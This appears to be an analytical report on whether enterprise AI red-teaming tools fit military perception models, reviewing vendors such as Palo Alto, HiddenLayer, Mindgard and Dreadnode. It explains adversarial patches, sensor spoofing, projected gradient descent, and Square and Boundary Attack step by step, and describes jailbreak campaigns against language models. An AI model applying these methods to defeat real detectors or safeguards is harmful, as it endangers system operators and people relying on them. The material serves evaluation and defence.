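# Do Enterprise AI Security Tools Fit Military Perception and Sensor Models?

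## What are military perception models, and what does an attack-simulation product do?

A perception model is a machine-learning model that turns sensor data into detections, class labels or tracks. Armed forces use such models to find vehicles in drone video, recognise targets in radar images, classify ships by their noise and identify radio emitters. An attack-simulation product, which vendors also market as automated AI red teaming, is commercial software that automatically sends hostile inputs to an AI system and scores the results. Vendors sell these products mainly for chatbots, AI agents and business classifiers, and some also sell to defence customers.

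The models that an attack-simulation product is built to test differ in kind from the military buyer's models. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates predictive AI, which classifies inputs or estimates numbers, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Most predictive models, including most of the military models above, are discriminative, meaning that they only assign a label or a score to an input. An attacker may target a generative system with prompt injection, which is text containing instructions that the model then follows. The usual attack on a predictive model is evasion, in which the attacker changes what a deployed model receives so that it misses or misclassifies something, without altering the model itself.

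### From the scene to the operator

*A Review of Vision-based Vehicle Detection for UAV-based Traffic Monitoring* (Ye and Kyrkou, 2026) surveys civilian traffic monitoring and gives a good public account of the software in a small drone that watches a road for trucks. A military detector needs much the same parts in the same order, though its targets have a reason to hide.

Light from the truck, the road and the trees passes through haze and a lens, and the camera's sensor turns it into a grid of numbers. Altitude, sun angle, vibration and the camera's processing all affect those numbers before the detector's software handles them.

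Next, the software preprocesses the frame by resizing it, rescaling its brightness values and padding its edges to fit the model's input. Resizing can remove important detail from aerial images. If a frame 3,840 pixels wide covers 200 metres of ground, a truck eight metres long spans about 154 pixels. Shrinking the frame to 640 pixels across reduces the truck to about 26 pixels and a one-metre pattern on its roof to about three. Some systems therefore cut the full frame into overlapping tiles and run the detector on each tile. Ye and Kyrkou report that one such method, Slicing Aided Hyper Inference, can raise average precision, a standard detection score, by up to 14.5% on aerial data.

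The model itself has a backbone that extracts visual features at several scales, a neck that combines them, and a head that outputs boxes. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) writes the whole detector as f = h ∘ g ∘ S, where S is the preprocessing, g the feature extractor and h the head. The output is a list of triples (b, c, s), where b is a box, c a class label such as "truck", and s a confidence score. On a drone, the whole detector may have to run on a small onboard computer. One system in Ye and Kyrkou's review runs in real time on less than four watts, and battery life is a main reason compact models remain the practical choice for drones.

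A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame and gives each vehicle an identity. DeepSORT, a widely used tracker, predicts where each vehicle should appear next and compares its appearance with earlier views. ByteTrack, a later tracker, matches the high-confidence boxes first, then uses the low-confidence boxes that older trackers discarded to repair tracks broken by blur or an obstacle. The system may also fuse the tracks with data from a thermal camera or a second drone, and it needs the drone's position to place the truck on a map. Finally, a person sees the labelled box on a screen and decides what to do.

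Other sensors change the early part of this chain most. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into a picture. NIST classifies SAR as image data, along with infrared and lidar (laser ranging), but brightness in a SAR picture depends on the shape, material and angle of surfaces. A pattern printed in ordinary ink barely shows up, so an attacker would need reflectors, absorbing material or a transmitter that sends back false echoes.

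A passive sonar classifier analyzes sound from underwater microphones, usually as a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy by frequency and time. Depth, temperature and other ships alter the sound before it reaches the microphones. An attacker would have to change the ship's own noise or play sound into the water.

A radio-signal model identifies the type of signal or the individual transmitter from a receiver's samples. These are commonly I/Q data, pairs of numbers that record the strength and phase of the wave. An attacker targets the model by transmitting a signal, which is distorted as it travels between the antennas.

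### The working cycle of an attack-simulation product

An enterprise chatbot is far easier to reach than any of these. A program sends text to an endpoint, the web address where the software accepts requests, and gets text back. The software receives exactly the characters a hostile user types, so a tester at a desk can do whatever an attacker can, thousands of times a day.

An attack-simulation product sends attacks to an AI system and checks the responses. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, describes the process. The tester connects the tool to the system and picks attacks from a library, which typically comes with the tool. Each attack is paired with a way of judging the response. If the attack is a request for John's phone number, for example, the tool looks for any series of digits in the answer. If a simple pattern isn't enough,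 a second AI model or a person judges the response. The tool also varies the attacks with synonyms, odd encodings or new formatting, repeats them because a model may answer the same question differently each time, and adds up the results. A person then decides how serious the successful attacks are and writes or approves the report. The whole process is repeated before deployment and at regular intervals afterward.

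In its guide, OWASP advises testers to send attacks through the system's production interface rather than straight to the model, so that the test includes filters and other protections. For text that an attacker has hidden in a document the chatbot will later read, OWASP suggests a dedicated test interface that carries the hostile text along the same route as any other outside document. Building that route takes some engineering in software, while the equivalent for a drone would have to pass through the air, the lens and the sensor.

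Judging the response also takes more work with a detector. The tester needs frames in which somebody has already marked every truck, and a rule for how closely a predicted box must match the marked one. A common rule, which Ye and Kyrkou use in their own experiments, accepts a box if the area it shares with the marked box is at least half of the total area the two cover. The tool can then compute an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that cause the error the attacker wants, under a stated limit on how much the attack may change the input.

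### Where an attacker could act, and with what knowledge

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. With white-box access, an attacker can compute which small change to each pixel most increases the model's error, take a step in that direction, trim the total change back to the permitted size, and repeat. This method is called projected gradient descent. Without white-box access, an attacker can estimate the direction from the model's confidence scores or from its labels alone. NIST says recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

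NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use interfaces that are open for normal use. That holds for a cloud service with paying customers, but an enemy cannot send a drone's detector a thousand trial images or see the boxes it draws. More plausibly, he would train or obtain a similar model, build the attack against that one and hope that it transfers, which NIST and OWASP both treat as a separate method. He might also recover a crashed drone and extract the model. OWASP lets testers skip the white-box attack when the attacker is unlikely to get the model's parameters, but NIST argues for testing against the worst-case adversary, which seems the better guide for equipment that an enemy can capture. A test result means little unless it states what access the tester had, and *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), from DARPA, the Pentagon's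 research agency, notes that most demonstrations so far gave researchers complete control of the data.

Where an attack happens matters as much as what the attacker knows about the model. A digital perturbation edits the data after the sensor has recorded them. A physical-world attack changes the scene or the signal before the sensor records it. For example, an attacker might fix an adversarial patch, a printed pattern optimised to make a model err, to the roof of a truck. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI that is still updated, counts both as forms of access to a model, which range from full knowledge of its internals to presence where the data originate. A separate MITRE entry, *Physical Environment Access*, describes physical attacks as modified versions of those designed for digital access.

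The modification is the hard part, because a file edit can set a pixel to an exact value, but a printed patch has to work despite changes from printing, viewing angle, light, distance and resizing. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches* represents the attacked image as x_adv = A(x, p, τ), where x is the original image, p is the patch and τ is the scale, rotation, viewpoint and illumination under which the camera records the patch. Attackers do not control τ, so they usually optimise the patch over many simulated values of τ to make it work across a range of views. This technique is called expectation over transformation.

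A patch is only one way to attack the drone's chain. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks on cars, ground robots and drones, describes projectors, lasers and infrared lamps aimed at cameras, and sound that blurs the picture by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) includes an attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes them. Further along the chain, false satellite-navigation signals can shift the drone's estimate of its position. The table compares these points of attack with those that a tool connected only to the model's interface can reach.

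| Point in the chain | What an attacker could do | Can the tool reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Fix a patch to the truck, hang netting, set out decoys | By imitation: it can paste a pattern into a recorded frame |
| Lens and light path | Aim a laser, infrared lamp or projector at the camera | By imitation: it can add glare to the frame |
| Sensor and stabiliser | Use sound to shake the stabiliser | By imitation: it can add blur |
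| Link from sensor to computer | Intercept and alter frames | Partly: it can send altered frames, but cannot show whether the interception would work |
| Preprocessing | Design a pattern for what remains after resizing | Only if the interface takes full frames |
| Model | Find inputs that remove, add or relabel boxes | Yes |
| Tracker | Displace boxes over a few frames to pull a track away | Only if the interface takes video and returns tracks |
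| Fusion and navigation | Spoof a second sensor or the satellite-navigation signal | No |
| Operator | Fill the screen with ghost detections | No |

Imitation is useful because it takes few resources and a tester can repeat it across thousands of frames. Its value depends on how closely the chosen values of τ, the added glare or the added blur match what the camera would have recorded, and the software cannot check this from inside the interface. OWASP's procedure for evasion accounts for this problem by having testers first ask whether an attacker could create the input, given lighting, noise and timing, and run a separate feasibility test if they are unsure. It gives the example of a low-resolution camera, which limits an attacker's ability to make small, precise changes.

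### Four tests of fit

Four questions decide how far a product suits a given perception model.

1. Can the tool accept the data? A drone detector takes frames or video and returns boxes, a radio model takes I/Q samples, and either may run on a computer with no web endpoint. Support for images is not enough to go by. A product may accept them only for a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text, and then have no means of scoring a box.

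2. Does it simulate an attack the enemy could deliver? The answer depends on both access and place: what the enemy knows about the model, and whether he can produce the change in the scene or the signal. A pixel edit that no printer, lamp or transmitter could reproduce fails this test, unless the enemy has a way into the data link.

3. Does it cover degraded data? Fog, dust, blur, long range and jamming worsen sensor data without any optimised attack. DARPA's *SABER*, a programme for testing battlefield AI, treats natural degradation and deliberate manipulation as separate problems, and a product may handle one and omit the other. The training data make the gap worse: Ye and Kyrkou found that most aerial vehicle datasets come from good weather, with little rain, fog, snow or night.

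4. Does it measure the effect on the whole system? A patch that hides a truck in one frame out of three may achieve nothing if the tracker bridges the gaps, as Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, point out for systems that follow people. The error can also run the other way, because displaced boxes in just a few frames can pull a track onto a false path and keep it there. A second sensor may cancel an attack on the first, yet of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues examined, researchers had evaluated only four under sensor fusion.

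## What do vendors claim, and what do their documents and contracts show?

Companies that sell attack-simulation products usually state their coverage in a line or two of marketing. Their technical documentation is more specific because customers need it to connect a system, choose which kinds of file the tool will send and understand when the tool counts an attack as successful. Where the two differ, the documentation is better evidence. Palo Alto Networks, HiddenLayer, Mindgard, Dreadnode, Cisco and F5 all sell such products. Most of their public explanations concern language models and agents, even when they advertise coverage of "predictive" AI or every kind of neural network.

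### What Palo Alto's image mode tests

Palo Alto Networks, a large American security company, sells its attack-simulation product as part of Prisma AIRS, a suite for protecting AI systems. The product's documentation page *Scan Modalities* lists four kinds of input: plain text, PDF or Markdown documents, PNG images, and MP3 or WAV audio. A buyer with a drone detector might see PNG images on that list and conclude that the product fits.

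In image mode, the tool sends a PNG file from a fixed library of attacks together with a text prompt. The image may contain, for example, the text of a harmful request. The test checks whether a model that refuses the request as text will comply when the same words arrive in an image, and whether a text-only filter will miss them. Palo Alto Networks suggests testing customer-support chatbots that accept screenshots and models that process images together with text. These are vision-language models, and the test measures how reliably they refuse harmful requests, not whether a model can detect an object such as a truck.

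The set-up instructions support the same conclusion. According to Palo Alto Networks' *REST API or Streaming or WebSocket Connection Method*, the customer supplies the endpoint's address, any login details, and a sample request and response. The customer marks where the tool should insert its prompt and image in the request, and where the language model's output appears in the response. The tool uses that output to determine whether the attack succeeded. The customer must switch on text attacks before switching on image attacks. The customer must also state the target's industry and use case, and can upload documents about the target's normal behaviour for the tool's AI judge to read.

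An engineer could still connect a truck detector to this tool with a small program that discards the text prompt, passes the PNG to the detector and returns any boxes as a line of text. The tool would then send a picture of a written request, the detector would find no trucks in it, and the judge would search an empty list for harmful content and presumably record a failed attack. After a few hundred of these attempts, the report would show that the model had resisted almost every attack, but the test would not have measured whether netting or a printed pattern can hide a truck. That result is worse than an error message because a buyer could mistake it for a pass.

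Audio mode has a similar limit. Engineers also store underwater recordings as WAV files, but a ship classifier doesn't follow commands or answer aloud. Palo Alto Networks describes sound clips that hide commands beneath noise or music, or that use particular tones and accents to get past identity checks. If the target answers aloud, the tool turns its speech into text before judging it.

Palo Alto Networks is fairly open about what its product is for. *Prisma AIRS AI Red Teaming Introduction*, the company's page for developers, describes it as a solution for "LLM Red Teaming" (LLM stands for large language model). Customers can also add their own sets of attack prompts and, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Targets*, write a custom adapter for a system that uses an unusual protocol. An adapter would help the tool connect to a detector, but the customer would still need suitable attacks, frames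 with the trucks marked and a way to score the detector's boxes.

### Broader claims from HiddenLayer and Mindgard

HiddenLayer, an AI security company with defence customers, makes a wider claim. In a January press release, it offers security for "Agentic, Generative, and Predictive AI Applications" (HiddenLayer, 2026). Under NIST's definition, predictive AI includes a truck detector. However, the claim covers HiddenLayer's whole platform, which finds an organisation's AI systems, secures their supply chain, tests them and protects them during use. Some of that work doesn't involve hostile inputs. For instance, a scanner can check a model file for malicious code whether the file holds a chatbot or a detector. HiddenLayer could therefore protect predictive AI, as it claims, without simulating an attack on a detector.

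HiddenLayer describes its attack-simulation component more narrowly. *Simulate Attacks on Your AI* mentions prompts, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safety rules) and attacks on individual tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. The company offers to find weaknesses in system prompts (a chatbot's standing instructions) and to push agents into unauthorised actions. The page does not mention image or sensor input. *HiddenLayer Automated Red Teaming for AI*, a listing by the reseller SoftwareOne, names agentic and generative systems as the product's targets, but not predictive ones. Both are sales pages, not manuals, so the software may accept more than they mention.

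HiddenLayer also advertises that its security requires no access to raw data or algorithms. A bank would welcome that, but it would hinder thorough testing of a detector, because testers need labeled frames and, for white-box attacks, the model itself.

Mindgard, a British company that grew out of research at Lancaster University, claims the most. Its *See Beyond the Prompt* describes the product as "neural-network agnostic" and includes vision and audio models among those supported. It also lists evasion, the relevant attack to test on a detector, among the risks the product can identify. The product needs only an inference or API endpoint, and Mindgard says set-up takes under five minutes.

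Five minutes is plausible for a chatbot, because the attacks and the judge come with the tool. With a detector, the customer would also have to supply labeled frames and a rule for matching predicted boxes to the labels. Mindgard doesn't explain on that page which image formats the tool accepts or how it would score a missing box. The successes it features there involve other kinds of systems. It found flaws in two programming tools, Google's Antigravity and Zed, and extracted hidden instructions from OpenAI's video generator. It lists its customers' industries as finance, healthcare, manufacturing and cybersecurity.

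A second page, Mindgard's *Offensive Security Testing for AI Systems*, offers tests of applications, agents and language models, "including image, audio and multi-modal models". An image model here could be a classifier, an image generator or a chatbot that accepts photographs. Mindgard may well be able to attack a vehicle classifier, and a buyer has more reason to ask Mindgard about this than to ask a company that mentions only prompts. But the claim alone doesn't establish what the attack changes or how the tool measures the damage.

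### Dreadnode's four attacks on classifiers

Dreadnode, an American company, gives much more detail. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an AI agent that plans and runs attacks from instructions in ordinary language. They claim their framework handles both generative systems and what they call traditional machine-learning models, including classifiers and object detectors. They argue that testers have until now needed separate software for each, such as Microsoft's PyRIT for generative systems and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for traditional models.

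The argument for a single framework is that attacks on chatbots and attacks on image classifiers use the same loop. The software proposes an input, sends it to the target, scores the answer and uses the score to improve the next input. The input is a reworded request for a chatbot and a slightly altered picture for an image classifier. This accurately describes many black-box attacks, so a company with a good tool for chatbots already has some of the software it needs to test classifiers.

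The catalogue of attacks is much less balanced. Dheekonda and colleagues list 46 attacks: 12 core jailbreaks, 29 more advanced attacks aimed mainly at language models, one that combines text with images and sound, and four for traditional models. Those four, SimBA, NES, ZOO and HopSkipJump, are all published black-box algorithms. The catalogue omits projected gradient descent, although the paper's background section covers it. That attack requires access to the model's internals, which an enemy could get from a captured drone, so a tester who relied on the catalogue alone would miss this threat.

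Scoring is a second limit. For traditional models, Dheekonda and colleagues measure how much the attack changed the input and how accurately the model still classifies it. Those measures suit a classifier that gives each image one label. But an object detector on a drone might return twelve boxes for one frame, and an attack might erase the box around one truck, shift the box around another, or add boxes for three trucks that don't exist. The paper doesn't explain how the framework would score these errors.

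The paper also includes no test of the framework on a traditional model. Its only case study is an attack on Llama Scout, a language model from Meta. The agent was given 68 goals, such as obtaining ransomware or biased job advertisements, and chose among three kinds of attack and several ways of disguising a request. It carried out 674 attacks in about three hours, and nobody wrote any code. This is reasonable evidence that the agent can quickly run a large campaign against a language model, but it provides no evidence about classifiers or about detectors on drones.

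The headline attack success rate of about 85% depends on what counts as success. By the paper's count, Llama Scout complied fully in 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%), complied partly in 20 and refused in 253. The 85% figure matches the 573 "findings" divided by the 674 attacks. If each attack produces at most one finding, at least 152 findings must come from refused attacks, and that is exactly the number the paper lists as low in severity. A detector test would raise the same issue, because a vendor could count an attack as successful when the detector's confidence in a truck fell from 0.9 to 0.6, even though the operator would still see the box.

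Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may misinterpret its instructions or choose poor attacks, that the AI judge can be wrong, and that no fixed catalogue can cover every technique. They also acknowledge that they haven't compared the agent's choices with those of human experts. They don't list the lack of a trial on a traditional model as a limitation, though it matters more to a military buyer than the ones they do list.

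The company's documentation for images, audio and video also focuses on language models. Dreadnode's *Multimodal Red Teaming* recommends models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon as targets. In its examples, a response scores 1 if it complies with a harmful request and 0 if it refuses. The tool can add random noise to an image or stretch a sound clip, as a tester might do to check how a sensor model handles poor data, but here the distortion is used to test whether a harmful request gets past the model's safety training.

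Still, customers can adapt Dreadnode's software more than the other vendors' products. The attack target is a Python function that the customer writes, which Dreadnode says can connect to any system. Customers can also write their own scoring rules. A capable team could wrap a detector in such a function, supply labeled frames and write a rule that counts the trucks the detector misses. Dreadnode's software would then provide the attack loop, records and reports, but the buyer's engineers would have built most of the parts specific to testing a detector.

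### Cisco and F5

Cisco, the networking company, sells a product called AI Defense. To test an outside model, the customer enters its web address and a request template, which must contain a placeholder for the prompt. The customer also specifies where in the reply the tool will find the model's answer. These instructions date from July 2025 or earlier, but the tests have come no closer to covering attacks on sensors since then. Cisco (2025) divides its tests into prompt injection, data privacy, security and safety in that year's data sheet, and uses nearly the same four headings in the 2026 version.

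The additions are for conversations and agents. Cisco's Explorer Edition includes an attacker agent that talks to the target over several turns and steers it towards a goal the tester describes in ordinary language. Its newer tests cover the tools an agent uses, the outside content it reads and the information it keeps between sessions. These are sensible priorities for a company whose customers are deploying agents, but they offer little to someone testing a radar classifier.

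F5, which sells software for running and protecting web applications, defines its target just as narrowly. Its *Getting started with Inference Red-Team* says that a test campaign looks for weak spots in large language models. Some campaigns use prompts from a library that F5 updates each month, and the tester can disguise these prompts with simple codes. In others, an AI agent writes the prompts. F5 also offers what it calls operational attacks. One sends unusual or random input to see whether the model breaks, and another checks the connection's encryption settings.

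In a product overview from October 2025, F5 adds tests that overload a service, slow it down or try to crash it. These could help a military buyer whose detector runs on a server at a ground station, because an enemy with access to the network might try the same thing. They would show whether the service stays available under strain, but not whether the detector still recognises a truck under netting.

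### CalypsoAI's work for the Air Force

F5's sample code still refers to CalypsoAI, the company it bought in 2025. On paper, CalypsoAI's earlier product came closer to meeting a military buyer's needs than any of the current products do. According to CalypsoAI (2021), veterans of the US Defense Department and DARPA founded the company in 2018 after seeing government AI projects stall because nobody trusted the models.

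CalypsoAI's product received public money from early on, through a programme that funds research by small businesses in phases. *(9) Trusted (Certified) AI* records a Navy award of $149,855 for work on ways to test and certify models, starting in November 2019. Under *Secure AI*, the Air Force awarded the company $3.25 million for a second phase that began in August 2020. CalypsoAI agreed to adapt its software, VESPR, to Air Force needs and to study attacks on the types of data the service uses. In the first phase, it had proposed to assess models with both white-box and black-box access.

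When the company launched VESPR publicly in June 2021, it named the Air Force and the Department of Homeland Security as early adopters. Paladin Capital Group reported that the company also planned, with the firms Noblis and i3, to provide testing to the Pentagon's Joint AI Center.

The fullest public description of the later version, VESPR Validate, comes from Carahsoft, which sells technology to American government agencies. Its *CalypsoAI Solutions for the Public Sector* lists evasion attacks, attacks on privacy, and stress tests for poor image quality, moving subjects, bad weather and image compression. For full-motion video, the software tested models written in PyTorch or TensorFlow, the two main programming frameworks for neural networks, against corrupted data and physics-based simulations of weather. CalypsoAI's brochure *VESPR Validate* offered the software to national-security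 users for airport scans and for drone imagery in adverse weather.

VESPR Validate also had a different kind of access, because customers uploaded the algorithm together with a set of test data, according to a CalypsoAI executive's article, as summarised by GovConWire. In principle, that is enough to run white-box attacks and count missed vehicles. The product did well on two of the questions that decide fit, since it accepted video and covered degraded data. It is unclear from the descriptions whether its evasion attacks could still work when printed and seen from a distance, or whether it measured the effect on a tracker. The descriptions also come from sellers, who published no error rates.

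CalypsoAI next turned to synthetic aperture radar. The record of a second Air Force award, *Improved Accuracy and Speed for GEOINT Missions*, shows $49,589 for a first phase and $735,253 for a second that began in July 2022. The company proposed applied research with the National Air and Space Intelligence Center, which analyses foreign air and space threats for the Defense Department. In August 2022 CalypsoAI announced that work had begun, and *CalypsoAI starts work with NASIC*, published by Intelligence Community News, reported that the company aimed to expand VESPR Validate to radar data.

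The public record doesn't show what came of the award. Its entry gives 23 October 2023 as the completion date, but the entry was last edited in June 2022, before the second phase had started, so this was probably the planned date. These documents contain no test results, no mention of a delivered radar module and no statement from the Center that it used one. Research awards of this kind often end in a report or a prototype, so the lack of a public product doesn't mean the work failed. A company profile in the same database, *Calypso AI Corporation*, lists no award after 2022, though it may be out of date.

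F5's current offering also shows no sign of VESPR's vision tests. Its overview and introductory guide don't mention VESPR, video or radar. Carahsoft's page for VESPR Validate was still online in May 2026, but it relies on market figures from 2021, and Carahsoft also distributes F5's overview of the newer product. Most likely, CalypsoAI stopped developing the vision tests when it turned to language models, and F5 bought a company whose main product was by then for chatbots and agents. F5 may still own the old code, and the Air Force may have kept a working copy, but buyers can't assume that either is available.

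The table compares VESPR Validate with the current products. Most of the web pages have no publication date, so for those the table gives the date of the copy.

| Vendor | Stated coverage | Documented inputs | Type of target | Access needed | Date of page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Models, applications and agents | Text, PDF, Markdown, PNG, MP3, WAV | Language models, including those that accept images or speech | Endpoint and login details | Undated; 2026 copies |
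| HiddenLayer | Agentic, generative and predictive AI | Prompts; no file formats given | Generative systems and agents | No raw data or algorithms, by its own account | Press release, January 2026; product page, August 2026 copy |
| Mindgard | Any neural network, including vision and audio | No file formats given | Applications, agents and models | Inference or API endpoint | February and August 2026 copies |
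| Dreadnode | Generative and traditional models | Text, images, audio, video | Mainly language models; four attacks for classifiers; custom targets | Model key, or a function the customer writes | Paper, May 2026; documentation undated, 2026 copy |
| Cisco | Models, applications and agents | Text prompts | Language models and agents | Web address and request template | July 2025 to September 2026 copies |
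| F5 | Models, applications and agents | Text prompts | Language models | Connection to the model | Overview, October 2025; guide, June 2026 copy |
| VESPR Validate, from Carahsoft | Computer vision | Images, full-motion video | PyTorch and TensorFlow models | Upload of the model and test data | Undated; May 2026 copy |

### HiddenLayer's place on a missile-defence contract

Among the current vendors, HiddenLayer has the most prominent recent defence award. In January 2026 it announced that the US Missile Defense Agency had chosen it for SHIELD, a contract with a ceiling of $151 billion that supports the planned Golden Dome missile shield. Missile defence depends on radar and infrared sensors, but the award does not prove that HiddenLayer tests models that process data from them.

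The type of contract rules out that conclusion. SHIELD is a multiple-award contract for an indefinite quantity of work. The agency first approves a group of companies, then issues task orders for particular jobs to members of that group. The ceiling is the most the agency can spend through the whole contract, and HiddenLayer isn't entitled to any particular share of it. *AI security provider HiddenLayer will have a spot on Golden Dome contract* (Daigle, 2026) also describes SHIELD as a way to issue orders quickly to qualified companies. HiddenLayer's announcement doesn't mention a task order, sensor or model.

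A task order wouldn't settle the matter either, because the agency could hire HiddenLayer for useful defence work that doesn't involve a radar classifier, such as scanning model files before installation, watching for attacks on systems in use, or testing an assistant that summarises reports for commanders. Better evidence would be an order that names a sensor model, or a test report that states the data, the attacker's access and the results.

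HiddenLayer attributes its selection for the award to past work for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which suggests that government customers have found its software useful. The company also offers a version that runs on networks with no outside connection. This removes a serious obstacle, because many commercial products run in the vendor's cloud, where military users can't send classified radar data. But it only changes where the software runs, so a tool that works by sending prompts will still work that way on a classified network.

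### What the vendors may not be publishing

Public pages are an incomplete guide to what vendors can do. Companies write them for their largest market, currently businesses with chatbots and agents. HiddenLayer couldn't describe classified work, and any vendor might choose not to disclose an attack that defeats a military sensor. Some may also test unusual models as a service, using their own staff and code that never becomes part of the product.

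Secrecy doesn't fully explain vendors' silence, however. A company can disclose that its software accepts video, scores bounding boxes and simulates fog without revealing anything about a particular weapon or sensor. CalypsoAI openly advertised full-motion video and weather simulation to the same government customers while it was working for the Air Force. A current vendor with a comparable product would have good commercial reasons to mention it. Silence is therefore some evidence that the capability doesn't exist, though weak evidence if the vendor has classified contracts.

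The product's design also affects how much a missing document should worry a buyer. Dreadnode doesn't document a test of a vehicle detector, but its customers can write their own targets and scoring rules, so a skilled team could clearly build one. An engineer could probably connect a detector to Palo Alto's or Cisco's product by discarding the prompt, but the attacks and the judge would still be the wrong ones, and replacing them would amount to building a different product. Mindgard and HiddenLayer don't explain on their public pages which inputs their software accepts or how it scores them, so a buyer can't make a similar judgement from those pages. Either company could resolve the doubt by showing the buyer its input specification and one scored run on a detector.

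## What does a high score from a digital image attack prove?

Mindgard has published one scored run on an image model, which classifies handwritten digits rather than detecting vehicles. Mindgard's January 2025 post, *AI Red Teaming for Image Models*, describes two attacks on a public classifier for MNIST, a standard set of images of the digits 0 to 9. The tool gave the classifier a risk score of 80% under Square Attack and 100% under Boundary Attack. Mindgard rated one threat critical and the other high.

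Whether a score of 100% means that the model has no resistance depends on how the attack works and how much it may change the picture. Both attacks come from published research. Dreadnode documents both and recommends Square Attack for images, and other vendors offer them too.

### How much may the attack change?

Both attacks make digital perturbations. The software treats a colour image 224 pixels square as a list of 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 × 3), each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). Researchers usually limit how much the altered list, x̂, can differ from the original, x.

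The L-infinity norm, written ‖x̂ − x‖∞, is the largest change to any single number in the image. A limit of 0.05 lets the attacker shift every number by up to 0.05, or about 13 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The L2 norm, ‖x̂ − x‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it restricts the combined change across the image. With an L2 limit of 5, the attacker could shift every number by about three brightness levels, or turn eight pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged.

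*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) defines an altered image x̂ as an adversarial example if the model's top label is wrong, the change stays within the limit ε, and every pixel value still lies between 0 and 1. Without the limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a truck with a picture of a cow and claim success.

### Square Attack, step by step

Square Attack is organised trial and error. It needs the model's score for every class but nothing from inside the model.

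1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in each stripe up or down by ε at random.
2. Send the image to the model and work out the margin, L = f_y(x̂) − max f_k(x̂). This is the score for the correct class y minus the highest score for any other class k. A negative margin means that the model has chosen the wrong class.
3. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, set the whole square to the original values plus ε or minus ε, again at random.
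4. Send the new image. Keep the square if the margin fell, and undo it otherwise.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the model gets the image wrong or the queries run out.

The side of each square is the whole number nearest to √(s × w²), where w is the width of the image and s is the share of its area that the square covers. Andriushchenko and colleagues start at 5% for L-infinity attacks, so the first square on an image 224 pixels wide has a side of √(0.05 × 224²), or about 50 pixels. With 10,000 queries, they halve the share after 10, 50 and 200 queries and at five later points, which shrinks the side to 35, 25 and 18 pixels, and eventually to 3.

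Solid squares work well against many image models because these models begin by scanning the picture with small square filters, and a block of changed pixels fills more of those filters than scattered pixels do. In a test on ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, changing squares instead of the same number of scattered pixels cut the average number of queries from 339 to 73.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tried the attack on three classifiers with 1,000 photographs and an L-infinity limit of 0.05. Among the photographs that each model had classified correctly, the attack failed on 0.3% for one model and on none for the other two. Successful attacks took an average of 31 to 197 queries, depending on the model. For one model the median was a single query, so the stripes that the attack starts with were enough to fool it at least half the time.

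### Boundary Attack starts with a success

Boundary Attack needs even less information because it uses only the model's final label. It starts with an image the model already gets wrong, usually random noise, and gradually moves it towards the original picture (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*).

At each step, the software tries a random sideways move that keeps the image equally far from the original, then checks the model's label. If the label is still wrong, the software moves the image slightly closer to the original and checks again. It discards any move that brings back the correct label, and adjusts the sideways moves so that roughly half of them keep the label wrong. The attack ends when the steps towards the original have shrunk to almost nothing, which leaves an image just on the wrong side of the model's decision boundary.

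Every image the software keeps along this path fools the model, including the first. A success rate would therefore be of little use, so Brendel and colleagues report distance instead, as the median of the average squared change per pixel value. On MNIST they reach 0.0036, which corresponds to a typical change of about 6% of the brightness range. By comparison, random noise differs from a black background by about 58% of the range. Both the slightly changed digit and the noise fool the classifier, but a person could still read the digit.

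Getting that close takes many queries. On ResNet-50, Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million queries per image before it converged, while DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient calculations. Brendel and colleagues note that a change people can barely see takes far fewer queries. In one example, after about 10,000 queries, an image that began as a Dalmatian looked like a cat to a person, but the model still labelled it a Dalmatian. Newer label-only attacks also need fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) reports high success rates with few queries on six image classifiers.

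### What do 80% and 100% count?

Mindgard describes Boundary Attack much as Brendel and colleagues do, as starting from an image that the model already misclassifies. It doesn't say how close the final image must be to the original, and its description of Square Attack gives no limit on how much the image may change. The published result therefore doesn't show whether the score of 100% is a serious finding. It would be if the tool applied a tight limit, but if the tool accepted any wrong label as a success, the score followed almost automatically from the method.

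The query counts also leave room for doubt. According to Mindgard's post, Square Attack sends 300 or more perturbations and Boundary Attack 3,000 or more, but it's unclear whether those figures are per image or for the whole run. Three thousand queries may be enough for one tiny picture of a digit, but spread over many images, they could leave a lot of visible noise.

The post also doesn't define the risk score. In the May 2026 instructions for its command-line tool, Mindgard sets a pass mark by dividing flagged events by total events. If the earlier score used the same formula, an event was probably a whole attack on one image, not a single query, because about half of Boundary Attack's sideways moves fail by design and a count of queries could hardly reach 100%. Mindgard also acknowledges that its software is sometimes wrong about whether an attack worked, and lets users correct the result.

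The number of images also matters. A score of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 99% if it comes from five images, and about 77% to 82% if it comes from 1,000. A buyer should also ask how a product counts images that the model got wrong before the attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues left them out of their query statistics. If a product counts them as successes, a classifier with 90% accuracy produces a score of 10% without any attack.

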